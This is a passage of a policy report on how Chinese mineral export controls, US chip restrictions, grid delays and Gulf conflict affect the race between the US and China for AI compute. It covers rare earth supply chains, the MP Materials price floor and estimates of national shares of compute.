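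The same test applies to American controls as to Chinese ones. China stockpiled foreign memory before US restrictions took effect, which delayed the shortage until about 2026. It also found other ways to get computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). On that forecast, without new restrictions, about two-fifths of China's advanced compute would have come through gaps in the American controls.

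The amount of production a mineral cutoff stops does not determine whether it wins a concession. In 2025 China obtained American concessions after a magnet shortage that lasted only about three months. In 2026 it severely cut Japan's supply of dysprosium and yttrium, but by October the dispute was continuing and Japan was looking to the United States for help. A government may concede before losing much production if it expects worse to come, or hold out through heavy damage if conceding would harm it more.

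### What the United States suspended or relaxed

The table lists American technology restrictions that Washington removed or put on hold during the trade negotiations.

| Date | Restriction | What changed | Evidence of a link to minerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Licences for chip-design software | Lifted after two months | The US imposed them partly because of China's rare earth controls |
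| July 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 chip | Nvidia expected licences soon | US officials disagreed about the link |
| November 2025 | Extension of export restrictions to companies owned by listed ones | Suspended for a year | Part of the deal in which China suspended its October rules |
| By February 2026 | Planned limits on Chinese telecom companies and data centre equipment | Shelved | Unnamed sources cited the trade truce |
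| November 2026 | The same ownership rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Ends on the same day as China's suspension |

The November 2025 deal also cut American tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). China promised to buy soybeans, restrict the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and end investigations of American chip companies. Because the deal covered so many items, nobody can tell how much the minerals alone were worth.

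The fact sheet also overstated what the United States received. It called China's promise of general licences "the de facto removal of controls" introduced since 2023, but the April 2025 rules stayed in force, as Free Malaysia Today's *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (2025) reported at the time.

After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said only that China would "address" American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, and about restrictions on processing equipment. In *China’s rare earth export controls show little sign of easing*, Benchmark Mineral Intelligence took the weaker wording as a sign that Washington had accepted the licensing system. Beijing's statements did not mention the promise, according to S&P Global's *US says China agreed to address rare earth supply concerns* (2026). The White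 House listed no new American concessions on chips.

The Trump administration also held back new restrictions outside the formal deals. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* report that export control officials were told to avoid tough moves against China. The Standard's *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs* lists shelved plans to ban China Telecom's American operations and restrict Chinese equipment in US data centres. After the truce, managers reportedly told the office that handles foreign technology threats to focus on Iran and Russia.

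### Whether minerals were the reason

American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China and Washington restricted in April 2025, was part of a deal for rare earths. On 11 June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China’s Critical Minerals* (2025)). On 15 July, after Nvidia announced that it expected to resume sales, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail (2025)). Bessent then described the decision to allow sales as "part of a mosaic" of things each side wanted, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

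China's commerce ministry denied that the H20 was part of the agreement. It said Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative, according to Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says*. The ministry had a reason to deny a trade, because it presents its mineral controls as security measures rather than bargaining tools. Bessent's earlier denial doesn't settle the matter either, because it came a month before the decision.

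The administration also had commercial reasons to sell the chip. According to Fortune (2025), Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become dependent on American technology, and Bessent did not want Huawei to set the world's standard. But the article concludes that Chinese pressure probably played a part too. Both explanations can be true, since an administration already inclined to sell the H20 would need less pressure to approve it.

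The link is clearest for chip-design software, because the United States imposed licence requirements on it during the mineral dispute and removed them as the dispute eased. But this was a small gain for China, since it only restored the situation before May. Suspending the ownership rule was a similar gain, since the United States had adopted the rule only a month before the deal. The H20 decision went further because it reversed a restriction that the United States had introduced for security reasons.

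Sanderson believes the mineral controls probably also influenced Trump's decision to reduce tariffs. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, says China's leverage "ties the president's hands".

### The test in November 2026

China's mineral leverage did not stop the United States from closing one of China's main routes to advanced compute with new chip rules on 16 November 2026. The rules took effect immediately and required foreign data centres to identify their end users if they served companies in China and several other countries. They also added licence requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China threatened countermeasures, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

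It may have delayed other measures. Trump suggested that Lutnick had held off on restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The United States had also extended its suspension of the ownership rule a week before the new rules (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

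Beijing did not use its minerals to retaliate. It could have restored its ban on selling gallium and germanium to American buyers by letting the suspension lapse, but it extended the suspension. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided how to proceed.

Xi Jinping also has domestic reasons to avoid a confrontation before a party leadership congress in 2027, so China's restraint doesn't show that its threat is empty. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described the suspension as a "re-escalation switch" that Beijing could use if the next American chip restrictions went further.

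## Building supply outside China

China can use minerals as a threat only while other countries lack their own supply. To make rare earth magnets without China, they need mines, separation plants, metal and alloy works, and magnet factories. If each stage is measured by the tonnes of rare earths it can handle in a year, then

independent supply = the smallest of (mining, separation, metal and alloy, magnets)

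A new mine outside China does not reduce dependence on China if only Chinese refineries can process its ore. Until 2025, the Mountain Pass mine in California sold concentrate to Chinese refineries, so mining more American ore supplied those refineries with more material.

Outside China, planned capacity for refining rare earths and making magnets is smaller than planned mining capacity. According to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, existing and announced projects there could mine over 50,000 tonnes of magnet rare earths a year by 2035, but refine under 40,000 and turn only about 18,000 into metal, alloys and magnets. Even if every project opened, more than 10,000 tonnes of mined material a year would still need a Chinese refinery or an additional one elsewhere.

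### What each stage takes

The IEA estimates that meeting demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years. The table divides this investment by stage. The times in the table are approximate, and most come from individual projects.

| Stage | Time | Investment needed | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Often ten years or more for a new deposit | Just over $10 billion | Ore rich in heavy rare earths; skill in leaching clay |
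| Separation plant | About 16 months to add heavy rare earths at an existing refinery | Just under $30 billion, probably including metal-making | Steel separation cells; data on how the elements divide |
| Metal and alloy works | Several years for some equipment | Included in the other rows | Efficient electrolysis cells; casting machines |
| Magnet factory | 2–4 years, plus customers' tests | About $20 billion | Presses; equipment for saving dysprosium |

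Metal-making and magnet-making are the least familiar stages. A metal works dissolves the oxide in molten salt and passes a current through the solution to release the metal. An alloy maker melts the metal with iron and boron and pours the mixture onto a cold spinning wheel to make thin flakes. The magnet factory grinds the flakes to powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field to line up the grains, and bakes it into a solid block.

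For magnets that must work at high temperatures, the factory can coat the block with dysprosium or terbium and heat it again. The metal spreads along the boundaries between the grains, where it is most effective, so the factory uses less of it. According to the IEA, only one company outside China supplies the equipment, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price.

A finished factory must still pass its customers' tests before it can supply them. Kitco's *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers* (2025) reported in November 2025 that MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, expected its Texas plant to begin commercial magnet production by the end of the year. Griffin's *What MP Materials (MP) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that, a year later, the company had only just passed those tests and was preparing its first shipments to General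 Motors. The company expects sales to grow slowly until the second half of 2027, partly because customers will use up their existing supplies first.

### Why heavy rare earths lag behind

Heavy rare earth ore and the plants to separate it are scarce outside China. China and Myanmar mine about 83% of the world's dysprosium and terbium, according to an IEA report posted by the investment firm Sprott.

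MP Materials aims to produce 200 tonnes of the two metals a year, partly from ore it buys elsewhere. The ore the United States mined in 2025 contained only about 23 tonnes of them, assuming the average content for that type of ore. MP has stockpiled several hundred tonnes of feedstock, but it will eventually need material from other mines. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* suggests that Brazil's Serra Verde and Aclara projects could supply it.

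In 2025, Lynas became the first company to separate heavy rare earths commercially outside China, at its plant in Malaysia. MP's first circuits for separating heavy rare earths were running by November 2026, and it expected to begin commercial production of dysprosium and terbium by the end of the year. Its chief operating officer warned that even a minor disruption can take weeks to fix. Samarium and gadolinium, which are also under Chinese export licensing, are due in the first half of 2028.

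### Why private investors hold back

Building a refinery outside China costs 20% to over 150% more than in China, and running it costs about 50% more on average, according to the IEA. Suppose a Chinese refiner spends $50 to make a kilogram of NdPr, the mixture of neodymium and praseodymium used in most magnets, and a refiner elsewhere spends $75. At a price of $100, both make money. If China raises its production quota and the price falls to $60, the Chinese refiner still makes $10 a kilogram and the other loses $15.

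An investor has to consider the risk of low prices before building, because a separation plant has few other uses. MP received only $47 a kilogram for its NdPr in the third quarter of 2024, according to Argus Media's *MP ups NdPr oxide and REO output in 3Q*. A long-term sales contract would reduce the risk, but buyers usually want to see a plant working before they sign one, and the developer needs the money earlier, to build the plant.

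### The MP Materials price floor

In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP at least $110 a kilogram for NdPr. Deese, Khan and Reese (2026), in *Concentrating Risk Without Promoting Resilience*, set out the terms. The guarantee lasts ten years from 1 October 2025. Each quarter, the department compares the floor with an average market price based on figures from Asian Metal, a price service in Beijing. If the market price is lower,

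payment = ($110 − market price) × kilograms sold or stockpiled

If the price is above $110, MP owes nothing until its new Texas magnet factory, 10X, is in full operation. After that, MP pays the government 30% of the amount above $110. The table shows the result for a quarter in which MP sells 1,000 tonnes, or a million kilograms.

| Market price per kg | Before 10X is in full operation | Afterwards |
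|---|---|---|
| $60 | Government pays $50 million | Government pays $50 million |
| $100 | Government pays $10 million | Government pays $10 million |
| $130 | No payment | MP pays $6 million |

At a market price of $60 a kilogram, the foreign refiner in the earlier example would earn $35 a kilogram with the floor instead of losing $15. The payment depends on the market price rather than on what MP's customers pay, so MP still gains by negotiating a higher price.

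NdPr cost under $60 a kilogram in China when the deal was announced, and the payments have shrunk as the price has risen. In the first quarter of 2026, MP Materials received $42.3 million, or about $42 for each kilogram it sold (MP Materials 2026). For the fourth quarter, the company expected a price of about $100 a kilogram and a payment of about $8. That payment is slightly less than the formula gives because of the company's product mix.

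The department also agreed to buy $400 million of MP stock and lend it $150 million for heavy rare earth separation. Including warrants to buy more shares, the government's stake came to about 15%. The department promised to buy 10X's magnets for ten years and guaranteed the factory a minimum level of earnings. The Center on Global Energy Policy puts 10X's capacity at 10,000 tonnes a year, but the Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* gives 7,000 tonnes for 10X and 3,000 for MP's expanded existing plant.

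Deese and colleagues estimate that the whole deal will cost taxpayers $0.9–2.7 billion. The floor alone would cost $1.1–2.1 billion, but the government's likely profit on its shares offsets some of that. The lower figures now look more likely. If the price stayed at $100 and MP reached its full output of 6,500 tonnes a year, the floor would cost $65 million a year, or $650 million over ten years. At $60 it would cost $325 million a year. China could therefore raise the cost of the policy by pushing prices down, but not enough to force the United States to abandon it.

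Deese and colleagues object that the deal concentrates public money on one company and may discourage competitors. They would prefer price insurance that any producer could bid for. That would be a better way to build an industry, but by their own account no other American company was close to replacing MP, so an auction in 2025 would have had few serious bidders.

A more basic limitation for AI hardware is that the price floor does not cover yttrium, dysprosium or gallium. It covers neodymium and praseodymium, which China does not include in its export licensing, and helps with the other three only indirectly, by keeping MP in business.

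### The other tools

| Tool | What it delivers | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Material during a cutoff | As soon as it is full | Filling it can worsen a shortage |
| Loans and equity | Money to build | When the plant opens, years later | No protection if prices fall |
| Tariffs | A higher price for non-Chinese producers | Quickly for existing plants | Manufacturers pay more |
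| Agreements with allies | Ore, finance and refining abroad | Several years to over a decade | Allies may want the same material |
| Recovery at smelters | Gallium and germanium | Sooner than a new mine | Many smelters are losing money |
| Recycling | Up to 35% less mining of rare earths by 2050 | Mostly after 2030 | Most magnet scrap is now in China |
| Designs that use less | Lower demand | Several years | Some products perform worse |

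A stockpile is the quickest protection. The IEA estimates that maintaining a year's supply of the at-risk magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China would cost about $200 million a year. The estimate covers oxides, metals, alloys and magnets, which matters because motor makers can't use oxides directly. If imports fell to 26% of normal, as Japan's yttrium imports did in early 2026, a year's stock would last about 16 months. That is longer than most disputes so far have lasted, but too short to build a new refinery.

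The United States announced a $12 billion public-private stockpile for civilian industry in early 2026, according to Industrial Info's *IEA Highlights Strengthening Rare Earth Supply Chains* (2026). Deese and colleagues warn that purchases for the stockpile could compete with those of European and Asian manufacturers and raise prices for everyone. The best time to fill a stockpile is while China is granting licences freely.

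Rich countries' public commitments to critical mineral projects reached about $65 billion in 2025, over four times the 2023 figure, but the IEA found that governments had paid out considerably less than they had promised. The US government has committed almost $3 billion to rare earth companies, according to Sanderson. That total includes about $1.6 billion in loans and equity for USA Rare Earth, which has no price floor. The lack of a floor limits the cost to taxpayers but leaves the company exposed if prices fall.

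Tariffs may have to support the price floor, which pays MP but gives nobody a reason to buy MP's products. Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials Announces Transformational Partnership with the US Department of Defense* predicts that Washington will need tariffs to keep out cheaper Chinese supplies. Tariffs on finished motors and drives would work better than tariffs on magnets alone, which would encourage manufacturers to import the whole motor.

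Japan has the longest experience of working with allies on mineral supply. It put $250 million into Lynas in 2011 and another $134 million into the company's heavy rare earth expansion in 2023. In 2025 it agreed to put up to €110 million into a French refinery. Lynas first separated heavy rare earths 14 years after Japan's first investment. The United States signed minerals agreements with Australia and Japan in October 2025. These agreements are unlikely to add much supply before the 2030s unless they lead to expansions of existing plants.

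Japan also cut its total rare earth demand to 30% below the 2010 level, according to the IEA, after the government and manufacturers worked together on new designs. Lower demand makes any shortage smaller, but it did not prevent the one in 2026.

Gallium and germanium need much smaller projects. Under the IEA forecast cited earlier, data centres will need about 93 tonnes of extra gallium by 2030, which one refinery recovering 100 tonnes a year could supply. In spring 2026, European buyers were paying around five times the Chinese price for gallium and almost three times for germanium, which makes recovery attractive for now. But China has enough idle gallium capacity to bring the price down again, so a new producer would need protection like MP's.

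The smelters may close. Zinc smelters now pay for concentrate instead of charging a fee to process it, and copper smelters outside China run at under 70% of capacity. Paying a smelter to stay open may therefore do more for germanium supply than opening a zinc mine. Purifying gallium for chips is another obstacle, because only one or two companies supply the equipment.

### What the plants produced in 2026

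Announced capacity says little about what a manufacturer can buy today.

| Company | Latest output or status |
|---|---|
| MP Materials, United States | 917 tonnes of NdPr oxide in the first quarter of 2026 and 1,018 in the third; first magnet sales due by year-end |
| Lynas, Australia and Malaysia | Separated dysprosium and terbium in 2025; expanding |
| Less Common Metals, Britain | Makes light and heavy metals and alloys; capacity about 2,500 tonnes a year |
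| Solvay, France | Separates rare earths; expansion could meet 30% of Europe's magnet demand by 2030 |
| Vacuumschmelze, United States | Magnet factory in South Carolina opened in 2025 |
| Iluka, Australia | Early commercial stage, with pilot quantities of metal |
| USA Rare Earth, United States | Own mine and oxide production probably several years away |

At its third-quarter rate, MP produces about 4,000 tonnes of oxide a year, 41% more than a year earlier. Sanderson cites an estimate that companies have announced, planned or begun building up to 50,000 tonnes of annual American magnet capacity, which could be ready by 2030. Magnets are about 30% rare earths, so these factories would need roughly 17,000 tonnes of oxide a year, more than four times what MP makes now. They would also need buyers, since the United States imports only about 3,000 tonnes of magnets a year, not counting those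 already inside motors and other products.

Most of that capacity is therefore unlikely to open on time. MP's chief executive, Jim Litinsky, goes further, saying that most projects now being promoted "will not work at virtually any price". He has a commercial interest in saying so, since he runs a competitor with a government guarantee, but the shortage of oxide supports his claim.

### Cost, pollution and Chinese know-how

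Higher costs are the weakest objection to building supply outside China. If rare earth prices tripled, a car would cost only 0.1% more, according to the IEA. The percentage increase for an AI data centre would be even smaller. The higher costs fall on magnet makers, which can't absorb them, so governments or final customers have to pay.

Pollution is harder to deal with. A country that accepts a refinery has to store its radioactive and toxic waste safely for many years, and residents may refuse. Relaxing the rules would speed up construction but could repeat the damage done in China.

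China's control of rare earth technology will mainly delay production elsewhere. Besides restricting exports of equipment and methods, China has taken away some rare earth experts' passports to stop them from working abroad, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. But other countries have working separation methods of their own. Plants in France and Estonia have separated rare earths for years using nitric acid, whereas Chinese plants mostly use hydrochloric acid. Countries outside China have much less experience with processing clay ores, making rare earth metals and producing the best magnets.

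### When the threat would weaken

China's share of rare earth refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Enlit World. If it kept falling by three percentage points a year, China would still refine about 70% of the world's rare earths in 2030 and 55% in 2035.

The project list supports a similar conclusion. The IEA expects world demand for magnet rare earths to grow by a third between 2024 and 2030, to just over 120,000 tonnes, which implies about 90,000 tonnes in 2024. China accounted for nearly 60% of that, leaving demand of around 36,000 tonnes elsewhere. The IEA projects 50% growth in demand outside China, which would bring it to roughly 55,000 tonnes in 2035. If every announced project succeeded, refineries outside China could meet at most about 70% of that demand, and magnet factories about a third.

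MP alone won't change this. Deese and colleagues expect its full output of 6,500 tonnes to equal 10–15% of the world's current NdPr supply, but on the IEA's demand figures it would be closer to 6%. Deese and colleagues conclude that MP would weaken China's hold on oxides but leave its dominance in magnets intact. Sanderson expects China to be able to influence foreign supply chains for the foreseeable future. Britain's target is also modest. By 2035, it wants no single country to supply more than 60% of any critical mineral it uses.

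The threat to AI hardware could weaken earlier, because its makers need only small amounts and can outbid almost any other buyer. MP plans to produce 200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year, more than the roughly 144 tonnes of dysprosium a year that Japan was importing in the first half of 2025. If MP and Lynas reach their targets, chip toolmakers could probably get enough of both metals by about 2028. One or two successful smelter projects could likewise provide enough gallium.

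Yttrium supply outside China will probably take longer to build. Mountain Pass ore contains too little yttrium to meet American demand, and the MP price floor does not cover yttrium. Chip toolmakers and turbine makers would have to share whatever new refineries produce, so a cutoff could still do serious damage at the end of the decade.

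## Turning delays into deployment speed and national advantage

The amount of AI compute grows so quickly that a delay of a few months leaves a country with much less compute than it would otherwise have. For the same reason, a country with several times as much compute as its rival may be only a year or two ahead.

### Converting compute into months

Suppose compute doubles every T months in two countries, and one has R times as much as the other. The follower will reach the leader's present level after

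lead in months = T × log₂ R

The logarithm is the number of doublings the follower needs. A fivefold lead is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at seven months per doubling.

The formula also converts a shortage into time. If a country plans to go from 100 units of compute to 200 in seven months, but 30% of the new capacity is delayed, it ends up with 170 units. That puts it 7 × log₂(200 ÷ 170) = 1.6 months behind its plan.

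The seven-month figure comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has since slowed. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Total compute is growing at nearly the same rate as the compute added each quarter. By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (a unit that expresses different chips as a number of Nvidia H100s), three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If additions grow 2.5-fold again in 2026, the total will grow 2.7-fold, doubling every 8.5 months. The calculations below use a doubling time of nine months. At that rate, a fivefold lead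 equals 21 months of growth, and the 30% slip equals a delay of 2.1 months.

The formula assumes that the follower keeps growing at the same steady rate. If growth slows everywhere, the follower takes longer to close a given lead. With a doubling time of 24 months, a fivefold lead would equal 56 months. A slowdown is plausible, given how much companies already spend on AI.

H100-equivalents also measure raw calculation, which doesn't always limit useful work. At the rate Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents doubles every five and a half months, so a fivefold lead in that capacity would equal 13 months of growth. Better software also lets a country do more with the chips it already has.

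A country's total compute is also a poor guide to how much any one developer has. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to uses such as ranking advertisements and social media posts. A smaller country that gave most of its chips to one developer could train a larger model than one would expect from its total.

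### American and Chinese shares

The newest estimates come from customs records, which cover most advanced AI chips because companies package nearly all of them in Taiwan and most cross a border to reach customers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the chips but a smaller share of the compute, because its chips are weaker on average. In the first half of 2026, the United States took 78% of new compute.

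Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, but some of their data centres are abroad, so these shares don't show how much compute is in each country.

Many articles still give shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Both figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counted only the AI supercomputers its researchers could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as lower bounds, because information about China's systems is limited.

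| What the estimate counts | United States | China | US lead at nine months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by location, chips sold since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | 26 months |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | About 34 months |
| Known AI supercomputers, 2025 | 75% | 15% | 21 months |

The two studies used different counts, so the fall from 15% to 10% doesn't show that China's share shrank by a third. Lists of large sites don't measure national shares reliably either. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, Liang (2026) reports that only three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres running or under construction in July 2026 were in China. But all the listed sites together represented only about 27% of the world's compute.

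Smuggling is the biggest uncertainty in China's share. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 10% of what chip makers had sold. At the top of the range, China's share would be nearer 15%, and the American lead would be about 20 months instead of 26.

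In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that over 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. If that figure includes servers and cooling, and all the chips were H100s, it equals about 860,000 chips, well within Epoch AI's range.

### If US grid connections slip by a year

If the same share of new American capacity opened 12 months late every year, and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the United States would fall behind its plan by the amounts below.

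| Share of new US capacity a year late | US compute as a share of plan | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 70% | 4.6 months |
| 100% | 40% | 12 months |

The loss grows only if the delays get longer or affect more sites. Otherwise it stays the same from year to year, because last year's late sites open as this year's fall behind. With 30% of capacity late, the American lead over China would shrink from 26 months to 23 and stay there until the delays ended.

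China would gain only in relative terms, since American export controls would stop it from buying the chips that lacked power in the United States. Other countries could gain more. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, modelled the life-cycle value of a 100 MW AI data centre in ten countries. The United States ranked second, just behind the United Arab Emirates (UAE). With a one-year delay, it fell to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A country that attracted a data centre because of American delays would keep the jobs and tax revenue for years after American connections sped up.

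In the model, a year's delay costs an American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million. These results support the argument that developers will pay for speed, but they depend on the site having revenue of nearly $200 million a month when it opens. If AI companies earned much less, delays would cost less and cheap power would matter more.

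The American share was 78% in early 2026, above its average since 2022, so grid delays have not visibly reduced it so far. But customs records count chips when they enter the country, so accelerators sitting unused in a warehouse for lack of a substation would still count as American compute.

### If China cuts off minerals for six months

A cutoff would slow the construction of new data centres, but the accelerators already installed would keep running. Operators would still need spare parts such as fans and drives, so a very long cutoff would eventually affect existing data centres too.

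If the cutoff stopped all accelerator production outside China for six months and companies had no chips in stock, the United States' lead over China would fall from 26 months to 20, assuming China's compute kept doubling every nine months.

A partial shortage is more plausible, because chipmakers have stocks and substitutes. Suppose production falls by 20% for six months. A country whose total would have grown from 100 units to 159 reaches only 147, which puts it one month behind. If production then returns to its planned level, the missing 12 units become a smaller share of the growing total, and a year later the country is only about 12 days behind.

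The loss would last longer if toolmakers could not deliver machines, and there might be no loss if TSMC's suppliers had six months of materials in stock.

The amount that US chipmakers buy from China is a poor guide to how much a cutoff would hurt them. More than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to US chipmakers come from China, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. Losing those supplies would do little harm if other suppliers sold the same goods, but it could stop a production line if the goods included yttrium oxide that the factory couldn't replace.

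China would gain a few weeks in a partial cutoff and up to six months in a total one. It could lose part of that gain because its compute also depends on foreign production. If Nvidia's suppliers made fewer chips, smugglers would have fewer to sell. Washington could also retaliate with more export controls. Epoch AI traced chips through tables of what each industry buys from others, modelling a disruption in Taiwan and a split between the US and Chinese economies, and found China 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Refiners outside China are the companies most likely to keep their gains.

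### If Chinese chip output catches up with Chinese power

China's spare electricity will not close the gap with the United States in AI computing in the next two years. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from nearly 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to about 1% in 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Nvidia's lead in production would then quadruple, which adds 18 months to it.

Imports would be faster. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, estimated that the American rule of January 2026 could allow up to a million chips like the H200 into China. Nvidia stopped these sales in November, but *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong and that Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

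If all of them went to mainland China, they would add about 30% to its compute at the end of 2025 and cut the American lead by about 3.4 months. They would need only about 1 GW of power, which China could easily supply. Chinese import policy and US export rules therefore matter more in the near term than additional generating capacity in China.

China's spare power could matter by around 2030 if Huawei produces the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s a year, as in Epoch AI's optimistic case. That is about as much compute as the world added in 2025. Even then, China would gain from its spare power only if the United States had chips it lacked the electricity to run.

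Suppose the United States connected only 7.1 GW of data centres in 2030, its record so far, and built no on-site power. Colossus 2 provides about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of computing equipment. If hardware becomes 40% more efficient each year, those data centres would hold about 23 million H100-equivalents, after allowing for the power used for cooling. Huawei's output would be half to three-quarters of that.

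China's advantage could then last for many years, because power lines and plants take so long to build. But the assumption is extreme, because American developers are already building gas plants on site, and Nvidia could sell the remaining chips to data centres in other countries. A power shortage would then reduce the share of the world's compute located in the United States much more than the share owned by Americans.

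### Building in allied countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition in which the United States and its allies build AI infrastructure together. Members would speed up approval of each other's projects, invest jointly where China dominates supply, as in mineral processing, and do safety research together. They would also agree on common rules for reporting AI incidents. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States can't host everything itself because its grid is short of capacity and voters increasingly oppose data centres. Some customers will also want compute nearby, either for fast replies or because local laws require it.

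Among the allies, Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Europe and Japan also have large capital markets. With India included, the coalition would generate much more electricity than China, though total generation doesn't show how much spare firm capacity it has.

Many allies are also slow to build. The table gives the paper's estimates of the time from project approval until chips are running, including for sites that generate their own power.

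| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| UAE (before the war) | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These rough medians leave out early planning and land permits, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had power for the first phase of its Abilene site in 13 months, while Colt took six years after buying land to open a smaller data centre in Mumbai.

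Europe shows how much allies would have to speed up. It has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects its AI data centres to grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031, if companies build most of the projects they have announced. Capacity would then grow by 60–80% a year and, with hardware becoming 40% more efficient each year, Europe's compute would multiply by 2.2–2.5 annually. If world compute keeps growing at its current rate, Europe would at best keep its share.

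Cheap electricity alone won't attract data centres. In the World Bank paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, Lokshin (2026) modelled trade in compute among 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware costs about the same everywhere. Stable regulation, access to finance and the trust of foreign buyers matter more. The results fit the Carnegie group's view that energy subsidies waste public money. They also suggest that a country could approve data centres quickly and still attract few customers if those customers didn't trust its courts or foreign policy.

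Hosting a data centre gives a country less control than owning one. The government can tax the site and decide which safety rules apply there, but the chips, the updates and often the model still come from American companies. An ally that wanted independence from Washington would therefore need more than a data centre on its own territory. The United States has a similar problem, because foreign governments could make demands on data centres that American companies depend on.

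### Gulf sites and the 2026 war

Gulf governments can order state-owned utilities to put data centres first, and they have plenty of money and energy. OpenAI's Stargate UAE, owned by the Emirati company G42, was due to reach 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028, according to Epoch AI. The second figure roughly equals China's total compute at the end of 2025.

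The war with Iran showed how exposed such sites are. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain, and its military publicly threatened Stargate UAE. The fighting also disrupted the ports that bring in construction materials. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm a rival.

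Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two war scenarios in their model. In a short war, projects open six months late, construction costs 10% more (not counting the computing hardware), and insurance costs 0.5% of the investment each year. The UAE goes from 3.5% ahead of the United States to 1.7% behind. A longer war doubles all three figures and leaves the UAE in sixth place, 7.8% behind.

The insurance assumptions may be too low. The same paper includes an estimate that war insurance cost $5 million for every $100 million insured after fighting began, 19 times the earlier price. If that is an annual rate, it is five to ten times what the scenarios assume, and fully insuring a $50 billion gigawatt site would cost $2.5 billion a year. That is far more than the extra cost of generating power on site in the United States.

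Losing even a very large site would hardly change the balance between countries. If world compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 125 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The 2 million planned for Stargate UAE would be 1.6% of that, or about a week's growth. The loss would be much worse for OpenAI, since the site would hold more compute than the company used in total at the end of 2025. The main risk to a country comes from putting many sites within range of the same missiles.

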